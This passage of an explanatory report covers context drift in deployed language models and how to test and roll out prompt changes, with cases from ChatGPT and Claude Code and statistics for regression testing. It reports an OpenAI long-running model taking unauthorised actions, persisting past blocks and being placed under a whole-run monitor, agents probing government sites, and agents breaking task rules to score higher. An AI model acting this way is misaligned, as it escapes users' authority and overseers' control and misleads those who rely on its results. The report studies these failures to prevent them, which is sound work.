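People also use ChatGPT for long personal conversations, where a wrong reply can do much more harm. The users themselves lengthen the context by continuing to talk. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

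OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. Since the training itself can't change during a conversation, this is a clear case of drift.

The statement appeared as the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered Raine crisis resources but often did not. According to Tech Policy Press, the lawsuit claims that OpenAI had tested safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. PPC Land reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm content in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. This gap may overstate the effect of length, because OpenAI built its newer tests from difficult cases.

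OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025. It also sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminded users to take breaks during long sessions. To test the update, it assembled long conversations based on real situations, choosing ones that were likely to make a model fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

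OpenAI didn't specify whether 95% of whole conversations were safe or 95% of individual replies. In the first case, one in twenty conversations went wrong. In the second, if errors were independent, a conversation with 20 difficult moments would go wrong 64% of the time. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

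Scores on OpenAI's other tests also rose between the August and October versions of the default model, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The share of acceptable replies increased from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of conditions like psychosis. But OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model tends to do better on such cases even if it is no better overall, because some of its failures will be on other cases. OpenAI avoided this problem by also using data from real use, where it estimated about 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide, but that figure covers conversations of every length.

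OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) describes these tests as typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad replies from older models. Sinha and colleagues similarly planted wrong answers in a model's history. A model can fail OpenAI's tests because the conversation is long, because it imitates the bad replies, or both. The tests are useful for finding failures, but they can't show how much of the problem comes from length.

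#### Using earlier messages as a warning

By May 2026, OpenAI was also working on a related failure, in which earlier signs of distress don't change a model's answer to a request that looks harmless on its own. They should change the answer, because they can change what the request means. Clearing the context, as Bing did, would make this failure worse.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two remedies. OpenAI trained the model to connect a request with warning signs from earlier in the conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that record such signs for use in later conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when there is a serious concern.

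In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the responses were safe. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

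The summaries add to the context, so they could cause problems of their own. OpenAI scored them at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained mistakes. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

#### A setback that the fixed test missed

Even if one model does well in long conversations, the next may not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) compares several ChatGPT models on two types of self-harm test. In the fixed test, the model writes only the final reply to an existing conversation. In the simulated test, another model plays a difficult user in an extended conversation, and the score is the share of all the tested model's replies that follow OpenAI's policies.

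| Model | Fixed test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 93.4% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on the fixed test but significantly worse on the simulated one, where about one reply in ten broke the policies. A change of model caused this drop, so it isn't drift in the sense used here. But it shows that developers who replace a model should repeat the long-conversation tests, even if the fixed-test results haven't changed.

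It is harder to know whether users were worse off. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate why this differed from the result with simulated users. The simulated users may have been more difficult than real ones, or the trial may have included too few dangerous conversations to show an increase.

### One added line in Claude Code

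In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The underlying models stayed the same, and developers who used them through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Effect on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | No direct change |
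| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Removed text |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Added an instruction |

The third change most closely matches the shop's situation. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write a lot. Anthropic therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. After several weeks of internal testing, none of Anthropic's evaluations showed a decline, and it released the line with the new model on April 16.

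While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic did not explain why a short instruction made the agent worse at programming. One plausible reason is that an agent limited to 25 words between tool calls has less room to work through a problem and leaves fewer notes for later steps. Anthropic says writing more makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems. A test of whether the model obeyed the limit would not have detected the decline in its programming.

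A drop of 3% is also easy to miss. If an evaluation has 500 tasks and an agent solves each one 70% of the time, two runs of the unchanged agent would differ by 3 percentage points or more about three times in ten. For the same reason, a drop in one evaluation out of many could be due to chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic published neither the number of tasks nor the margin of error. It also said that the line lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the same line might have been harmless in a different prompt.

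#### The deleted reasoning

The second change shows that removing context can also make results drift. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature that deleted old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The provider no longer had stored results for such a session, so deleting the reasoning was meant to save time and money.

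The software should have deleted the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current task. It kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

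The agent's context still showed its edits and tool calls, but not why it had made them. The shop would have a similar problem if it kept a record of every refund but deleted the assistant's reasons. If the customer then asked for a second refund, the record would show that the assistant had paid her once, but not whether the payment covered the item she was now asking about.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It affected only sessions that a user had left idle, which a short test would never include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

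#### How the changes hid one another

Each change affected different users at different times. Someone who worked without long breaks could notice the lower reasoning effort but would never encounter the bug, while someone who returned to old sessions in early April might encounter both. The complaints looked to Anthropic like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, the company could hardly distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

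InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the three changes as overlapping, but based on their dates, only the first two did, from March 26 to April 7. Anthropic had reversed one of these and fixed the other before it added the length limits on April 16, the same day it released Opus 4.7. Comparing results from before and after that date would therefore have mixed the effect of the new instruction with that of the new model. Anthropic could separate the two effects only by running both models with and without the instruction.

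According to InfoQ, an outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, found that the agent had become more likely to start editing before studying the code. This fits the changes Anthropic described but can't show which of them was responsible. InfoQ also repeats a user's claim that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote software to counteract five kinds of failure and saw better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because the software countered several suspected problems at once.

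Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to continue its ablations, and to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the public version.

The case matters to anyone who uses a finished product instead of building on a model directly. The shop can tell drift from a change in the model by rerunning its old questions with its old system prompt. Claude Code's users can't run this test because Anthropic writes the system prompt and can change it without their knowledge, so they can't tell whether worse results come from an added line or a worse model.

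### OpenAI's long-running model

Long sessions also caused problems for an OpenAI model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture, and it let some staff use the model under monitoring. Here, the context grew mainly through the model's own work.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the model sometimes took actions its users had not authorised while pursuing its tasks. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

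OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model kept to its users' wishes for longer. This suggests that forgotten instructions had contributed to the unwanted behaviour, but OpenAI published no figures on how quickly the models forgot or how much the training helped.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in some cases the model's own comments showed that it knew about a restriction, so reminding it of the rule would do little. OpenAI gives more weight to the model's persistence, since earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when something blocked their work. A model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted, even if it remembers every instruction.

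OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It built new tests from the incidents, because tests designed for shorter tasks had missed them.
- It trained the model to remember instructions and to avoid unauthorised actions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it for the user to inspect.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

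The monitor covers the whole run because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. For example, the shop might issue three partial refunds that each fall below the amount that requires a manager's approval but together exceed the price of the blender.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its actions and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. After restoring limited access, the company saw no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks, though it paused development again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed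 Government Sites*.

OpenAI made all four changes before restoring access, so the better results don't show how much each change helped. This was reasonable for a company that wanted to prevent further incidents, but a developer who can make only one of the changes learns little about which to choose.

### What the companies' accounts can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can occur outside a laboratory. Such cases are useful because most of the controlled experiments use invented tasks, and their results might not apply to real customers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all found failures in real use that their earlier tests had missed. In at least three of the four cases, the failures depended on long or resumed sessions, which short tests don't include.

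The accounts give much less information about how often such failures occur. Microsoft's 1% is the share of conversations that were very long, and some of those probably went well. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but it didn't publish how often long conversations of this kind led to a harmful reply. It also warns that its test error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose the test cases for their difficulty.

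Even a company with access to every conversation has trouble measuring rare failures. OpenAI notes that its small trials with real users give very uncertain estimates because such failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and a company uses a new version for 100,000 conversations and the old version for another 100,000. If the versions are equally safe, the company should expect about ten failures in each group, but the two counts will differ by six or more about one time in five. Thirteen failures with the new version and seven with the old would therefore be weak evidence that the new one is worse.

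Causes are also hard to establish from ordinary use. People who have very long conversations with a chatbot may differ from other users, for example by being lonelier or more determined to provoke it. If their conversations go wrong more often, length may not be the reason. A company could test this by comparing the model's replies to the last message of a long conversation with and without the earlier messages. Of the four accounts, only Anthropic's includes a comparison that isolates one piece of text, and the effect of that text depended on the rest of the prompt.

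The companies wrote all four accounts themselves and chose what to include. They had reason to admit problems that users had already noticed, and these admissions are fairly credible because they were embarrassing. Their claims about how well the fixes worked deserve more caution, since the companies benefit if customers believe them and have published little of the data behind them.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Bing, ChatGPT and Claude Code had enough users for a rare failure to produce many complaints, and their developers had staff to investigate. If the shop's assistant wrongly gives the warranty rule to one in 500 customers who ask about a return, most of those customers will keep the blender, and the shop may never hear about it.

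## How to add material and widen use in stages

Adding material in stages is slower than adding it all at once, but it gives the shop a record of how its assistant did before and after each stage. The shop relies mainly on regression tests, rerunning a fixed set of cases after every change to see whether anything that worked has broken. No test covers everything customers do, so the shop then releases each change to a few customers before the rest.

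### The procedure for the shop's assistant

Starting again from its first ten instructions, the shop would go through these steps:

1. Record a baseline. The shop saves the prompt, the settings and the exact model version, and runs the test cases several times to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
2. Add one block, such as ten instructions, a chapter of the manual or a single tool.
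3. Run the test cases several times on both the old version and the new one, on the same day.
4. Compare the results, and keep or revert the block by a rule written down before the run.
5. Release the new version to a small share of customers, wait for a set time, and widen the release if the results hold.
6. Start on the next block.

The old version runs again in step 3 because the provider may have changed the model since the baseline. For the same reason, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of cases whenever the model version, the prompt or the method of finding documents changes, and after major updates to the documents.

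Each block of instructions should be small enough to revert as a unit. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes software switches that let engineers turn off each change independently, and the shop could give each block its own switch. Later blocks need more checking than earlier ones because they create more pairs of instructions that might conflict. Going from ten instructions to twenty adds 145 pairs, and going from forty to fifty adds 445.

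The rule for step 4 has to define what counts as broken. An ordinary program should give the same output as before, but the assistant words its replies differently every time. Deciding which variations in a language model's behaviour a test should accept is an open problem, according to the research agenda *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026). The shop only needs a narrower rule that counts a new factual error or a promised refund as a failure, but not a change of wording.

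### What the tests must contain

The best test cases come from failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, and says that an agent should pass nearly 100% of its regression tests. *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md* describes a similar practice at PostHog, which sells testing and analytics software. The company records mistakes that its installation agent makes and reruns the agent on about 40 sample apps to check its instructions. Most of the shop's forty additions followed a complaint, so the shop already has material for many test cases.

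Old test cases have to stay in the set when new ones are added. If the shop tested its gift-card instructions only on questions about gift cards, it would never see how they affect answers about returns. Each instruction also needs cases where it shouldn't apply. Anthropic learned this when it tested web search in its chat product. A model tested only on questions that need a search might end up searching for almost everything. The rule against promising refunds needs a case where the customer is entitled to a refund and the assistant should say so.

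Test contexts should be as long as those in real use. The shop could ask the blender question at messages 3, 15 and 30, with the manual and all twelve tools in place. For messages 15 and 30, it can take real conversations and replace the last question, or have another model play the customer. Replaying a real conversation is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it tests only one reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as its predecessor on replayed conversations but worse when another model played the user, so the shop should run both kinds of test. It should also include a conversation that a customer resumes the next day.

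Conflicts between instructions need their own test cases, because they appear only when one message triggers both instructions. Fifty instructions form 1,225 pairs, which is too many to test individually, and most of the pairs are unrelated. The shop could have a person or a model compare each new instruction with the existing ones and list the pairs that might conflict, then write a test message that triggers both instructions in each listed pair. For example, a customer who asks in Spanish for the full returns policy without giving an order number triggers at least three of the shop's rules at once.

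Anthropic advises checking the result of an agent's work rather than the exact steps it took. For a refund, that means looking in the payment records, since an assistant can say it sent the money when it didn't. The shop also needs separate checks for broken rules, because breaking a rule can improve the result. An assistant that refunded everyone, for example, might do very well on customer satisfaction. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents worked on improving a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven highest-scoring runs.

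Even a good test set misses instructions that become wrong when something outside the prompt changes. PostHog had told its coding agents to send all changes through an automated queue, then paused the queue and forgot to update the instruction. The agents followed the outdated rule for 21 hours, and one engineer's change was stuck for ten of those hours. If the shop cuts its return period, its prompt and test cases will both still contain the old figure, so the assistant will pass the tests while giving the wrong answer. Whoever changes the policy has to update the prompt and the tests together.

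### How many runs the comparison needs

Few developers run enough cases to detect the changes they are looking for. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on the flight-delay task. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

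Scores can vary between identical runs even on a large test set. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. With nothing changed between runs, each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the results repeatable. They estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes nine runs of the whole set per version, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

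The shop can calculate its own requirement. Suppose that the old version succeeds with probability p<sub>1</sub> and the new one with probability p<sub>2</sub>. The shop accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of independent cases it needs for each version is then about

n = 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

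The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small drops are very expensive to detect:

| Success rate before and after | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 90% and 86% | 1,030 |
| 90% and 87% | 1,770 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 |

With only 50 cases per version, the success rate would have to fall from 90% to about 68% before the shop could reliably detect the drop. Anthropic's 20 to 50 cases are enough early in development, when changes tend to have large effects, but a test that small could easily miss a drop of a few points.

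The table also shows a weakness of adding instructions in small steps. If each of four blocks of instructions lowers the success rate by one point, a test with 1,770 cases will probably miss all four drops, and the success rate will end up at 86%. The shop should therefore compare each new version with the original ten-instruction version as well as with the previous one. It needs only about 1,030 cases to detect the combined drop of four points.

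Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because differences in difficulty between cases matter less. Suppose a new block turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The success rate still falls by three points, but about 600 cases are enough to detect the drop instead of 1,770. Miller (2024) recommends this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, under assumptions about how closely the two sets of scores agree.

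Repeating a case is useful but doesn't replace writing new ones. In another of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Running a hundred cases ten times can show precisely whether the assistant has changed on those cases, but they represent the shop's customers less well than a thousand different cases would. Ten rewordings of the blender question also provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the true uncertainty was three times what the usual formula gave.

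Some failures, such as promising a refund against policy, are so serious that the shop wants to see none. If the assistant makes no such promise in 300 independent cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% all 300 would go well only 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, n cases without a failure bound the rate at about 3/n. A 1% rate may still be too high, since it would mean about two improper promises a day if 200 customers a day ask for refunds. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

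A long series of blocks creates the opposite risk, that the shop will reject a harmless one. Four blocks of instructions, five chapters of the manual and twelve tools make 21 comparisons. At 5% significance, half of the false alarms are apparent drops, so each comparison has a 2.5% chance of rejecting a harmless block, and the chance of at least one such mistake is about 41%. The shop can deal with this with little extra work by retesting a rejected block on fresh runs.

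### Finding the cause of a drop

If the assistant has already got worse and nobody knows why, the shop can remove instructions one at a time and rerun the tests, as Anthropic did to find the instruction that had harmed Claude Code. Doing this for all fifty instructions means testing 51 versions, including the full prompt. At 1,770 cases per version, that is about 90,000 conversations. Two or three harmless instructions would probably also appear to matter by chance.

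Removing a line also shortens the context, so an improvement doesn't prove that the line's content did the harm. *VibeMemBench* (2026) controlled for this when testing coding agents that received records of earlier work. The researchers suspected that instructions in those records were misleading the agents. Deleting the suspect lines raised the average number of successful attempts out of four by 0.60, but deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48. They conclude that the volume of text did the damage. The result at least shows that most of the gain didn't depend on which lines they deleted. A shop that tests its manual by removing a whole page could run the same check by removing a different page of equal length instead.

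Halving is faster when a single instruction causes the fault. The shop removes twenty of the forty added instructions and tests again. If the fault disappears, the cause is among the twenty removed, and if not, it is among the rest. The shop keeps halving the group that contains the cause and finds the instruction in at most six rounds.

But any round can give the wrong answer, because results vary between runs. If every round has a 90% chance of being right, all six are right only 53% of the time. The shop can avoid this by testing each round on one case that fails often, instead of averaging over the whole test set. If the blender question goes wrong in 5% of runs without the additions and 60% with them, 20 runs per round are plenty. Once the shop finds the instruction responsible, it should rerun the full test set without that instruction, because removing it may break something else.

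Halving can also fail when two instructions cause the fault only in combination. If two of the forty clash in this way, there is a 51% chance that they fall in different halves, and then neither half causes the fault on its own. *Delta debugging*, a method from ordinary software, handles this case. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes how it tests subsets of the possible causes until every remaining item is necessary for the failure. If neither half causes the fault, it divides the list into smaller parts and tests each part alone, as well as the whole list without that part. *DDOR* (2026) applies the method to language models to find the shortest piece of a prompt that triggers an unnecessary refusal.

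Combinations of instructions cause different problems for ablation. If two instructions clash, the fault disappears when the shop removes either one, so both appear responsible and someone has to decide which to keep. If two instructions each cause the same fault separately, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how much the effect of combined prompt instructions can differ from what separate tests predict. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 prompts, which combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. For each combination of all three, they added up the effects of its parts and compared the sum with the actual result. GPT-4o-mini did 12.2 percentage points worse than predicted when told to answer in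 JSON (a structured data format), act as a senior developer and be thorough. Some of these instructions had done no harm, or had even helped, when tested alone.

The GPT-4.1 models showed no such effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better with structured formats. The 12.2-point figure is also the largest among 40 combinations of prompt and model, each tested with a single attempt per problem, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Even so, a developer can't assume that instructions that are harmless separately will be harmless together, or that a result for one model applies to the next.

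Testing every combination is impractical, since fifty instructions form 19,600 groups of three. Statistical designs can spread a few tests evenly over many combinations. *TCARD* (2026) used one to screen 15 prompt components, testing 21 of the 455 possible three-component prompts. This measures each component alongside different components, which is more realistic than testing it alone. But 21 results can't separate the effects of all 105 pairs, so the design is better at finding individual components that help or harm than at finding pairs that clash. The shop's list of suspicious pairs is a more practical place to start looking for clashes.

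### Running the new version silently

After a block passes its tests, the shop can try it on real messages. Its software sends each message to both the old and new versions, shows the customer only the old version's reply, and stores the new one for comparison. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this as traffic teeing. The shop can test the new version on real questions in their real proportions, but it pays for two replies to each message.

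Silent running has a serious gap when it is used to test conversations. Each customer message responds to the old version's last reply, so the new version always continues from replies it didn't write. If the new version tends to make a wrong guess in its second reply and rely on that guess later, silent running will record the guess but not its later effects. The new version's performance at message 30 could therefore look better than it will be in use, when the context is full of its own earlier replies.

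Tools are another difficulty, because a silent version that really books couriers is no longer silent. Google warns of the same danger in tests of billing systems, where artificial requests can lead to real charges. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out a series of steps for agents that act:

- The agent only reports what it finds.
- It proposes actions, which people review before anything happens.
- It carries out actions on a safe copy of the real system, if a preview isn't enough.
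- It acts on the real system.

Reviewing proposals tests the agent's judgement, while the safe copy tests whether its actions work, for instance whether two requests for the same refund produce two payments. GitHub also advises storing each proposal when the agent makes it, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. The shop could have its assistant propose refunds for a month and count how often staff disagree before letting it pay anyone.

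### Releasing to a small share of customers

Only a live release shows how customers respond to the new version's own replies. Engineers call a small first release a canary. Google typically widens a change to between 1% and 10% of users before going further, which limits how many people a fault can reach.

The shop has to count results separately for the two groups. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. That could easily pass for ordinary variation, but comparing the groups would make the fault obvious. Comparing this week's results with last week's is also risky, because customers' questions change with the day and the season. A version that went live just after Christmas would get far more questions about returns than the one before it. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj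 and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's approach, which combines gradual release with controlled experiments so that each wider release also compares the new version with the old one.

A customer should stay with one version throughout. If the software chose a version for every message, the old version would have to continue from the new version's replies, and a fault in the new version would count against both. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) describes releasing to one region at a time as a coarse-grained strategy. This keeps the groups apart but makes them less alike, because customers in one country might own different appliances or have different legal rights to return them.

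Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping releases make it hard to tell which one affected the results. The shop should apply this rule to every way of widening use. If it raised the share of customers from 5% to 25% in the same week that it allowed longer sessions and automatic refunds, it would again be unable to tell which change had affected the results.

#### Why long sessions need their own count

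An overall failure rate can hide a large deterioration in rare conversations. Suppose that 1% of the shop's sessions are long, roughly the share of very long conversations that Microsoft reported for Bing. With the old version, 5% of long sessions fail and 2% of the others do, so the overall rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.03%.

The new version triples the failure rate of long sessions to 15% and leaves the others unchanged. The overall rate becomes

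0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.13%.

By the formula above, detecting a rise from 2.03% to 2.13% across all sessions takes about 319,000 sessions per version. If the shop counts long sessions separately, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% among them takes about 137 long sessions per version. Collecting that many long sessions takes about 13,700 sessions of all lengths, which is less than a twentieth of 319,000.

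The formula is least accurate for small samples like this one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, argues that the usual error bars are far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred cases. A standard correction raises the 137 to about 157, and the shop would be wise to collect more than that.

The same reasoning applies to any group of related cases that might fail together, such as questions about warranties or conversations in Polish. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an argument by Ma and colleagues that developers should track regressions by such groups, since single cases vary too much and an overall average is too coarse. The shop should choose its groups before it sees the results, because with enough groups, one will look worse by chance.

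### How long to wait

A soak period is a set time when a change runs at limited scale before the developer releases it more widely. Google recommends making the period long enough, and the share of traffic large enough, to represent normal use. For slow processes, the period should cover at least one task from start to finish. A customer who gets the wrong return address may not complain until the parcel comes back two weeks later, so a three-day soak period would miss the failure however many customers took part.

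Rare sessions can require an even longer wait. If the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and gives the new version 5% of them, that version gets about one long session a day and takes more than four months to reach 137. At a 50% share, it takes two weeks. The early, small stages of a release can catch only frequent or very obvious failures. Google suggests checking for clear signs of trouble, like crashes, in the first small stage and using subtler measures once the share is larger. For long sessions, the shop would do better to generate 150 or 200 simulated ones per version before release, then use the live release to check whether real ones go similarly.

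### Stopping rules and rollback

The shop should decide before the release what would make it stop. People who check results every day tend to stop after a bad day or widen use after a good one. If the shop checks ten times as data accumulate and acts the first time a difference passes the 5% significance threshold, it has about a 19% chance of acting even when there is no real difference.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of sessions in advance and compare only once, at the end. Another is a sequential test, which lets the shop check the results after every session because its thresholds are set to allow for repeated checks. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts a classic sequential test, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to AI agents, for which each trial can cost up to a dollar.

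Suppose the shop knows that 5% of its long sessions normally fail, and it wants to stop if the rate has reached 15%. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each success multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. If the shop tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the problem, it reverts the change when the product of these numbers reaches 16 and keeps the change when the product falls to 0.21. Three failures in a row are enough to revert, and 15 successes in a row are enough to keep the change. The test needs roughly 30 long sessions on average. It needs so few partly because it assumes the old rate is known, so an error in that rate would distort the result.

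Some events, such as one large refund to the wrong person, should stop a release without waiting for a statistical comparison. The shop also needs absolute limits, because both versions can get worse together. If the provider changes the model halfway through the release, for example, customers in both groups may get equally bad answers. Google suggests choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measures, since somebody has to maintain a definition of acceptable behaviour for each one. If a definition is too strict, it will cause false alarms and people will learn to ignore them.

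When a release crosses a limit, the shop should roll it back before looking for the cause. Google's tools roll back a change automatically if it fails its observation period. Rolling back a prompt means switching back to the saved version, which takes seconds if the shop has kept everything that goes with that version, including the tool descriptions and the manual.

Rollback fully undoes a change only for new conversations. Conversations already under way still contain the withdrawn version's replies, and in *Inherited Goal Drift* some models kept following their old goal after researchers reversed it in the system prompt. The shop could pass these conversations to its staff, or restart them with the customer's messages and a record of any actions taken. Rollback also doesn't recover refunds or recall parcels, so the log has to record which version served each customer. The shop can then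 find the people who received wrong answers, write to them, and add their questions to the regression tests before it tries the block again.

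## How well staged rollout is known to catch drift

Releasing every block in stages takes the shop time and money, so it needs to know how many faults the method would catch. The ideal experiment would have some teams release prompt changes in stages and others release the same changes to everyone at once, then compare the harm to users. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, either for prompts or for anything else in a model's context. The existing evidence comes from a simulation with much simpler models, experience with ordinary software, individual cases and surveys of what companies do.

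### Evidence from simpler models and ordinary software

The simulation comes closest to a controlled test, and its result is unfavourable to staged rollout. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) ran small prediction models on 13 streams of data, including flight and weather records, and retrained them when the data seemed to have changed. In one version, each retrained model replaced the old one immediately. In another, it first had to pass a two-stage canary. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining and rollbacks, and each retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction did.

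The canary lowered the score on 11 of 13 streams, raised it on one and made no difference on the other. It rejected many retrained models that would have done better than the old ones, and on one stream it rolled back an average of 57 models per run. No single trial size was right for every stream. In a related version of the system, sending 10% of the traffic to the new model instead of 20% raised the score on one stream and lowered it on another.

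The simulation may be weak evidence about prompts. Its old models were often already failing because the data had changed, so rejecting a new model often kept a failing one in use, whereas the shop's old prompt usually still works while a new one is on trial. The score also treats all wrong predictions as equally bad, so preventing a rare disaster barely improves a canary's score. But the simulation shows that a canary can block good changes. If the shop cuts its return period, for example, the old prompt is wrong from that day, and the shop should correct it for everyone at once.

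The evidence from ordinary software is more favourable. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automated health checks that compare computers running a change with computers that aren't. Every change to Meta's code or settings must pass these checks. The paper reports that they prevent a significant number of incidents a year from changes that had passed all earlier tests, but it gives no count, and its authors work for Meta.

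Meta's standard checks cover things like crashes, memory use and error rates. An assistant that gives a customer the wrong returns rule doesn't crash, so the shop would need a person or another model to judge the answer. False alarms are also a problem. Meta took a year to reduce its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

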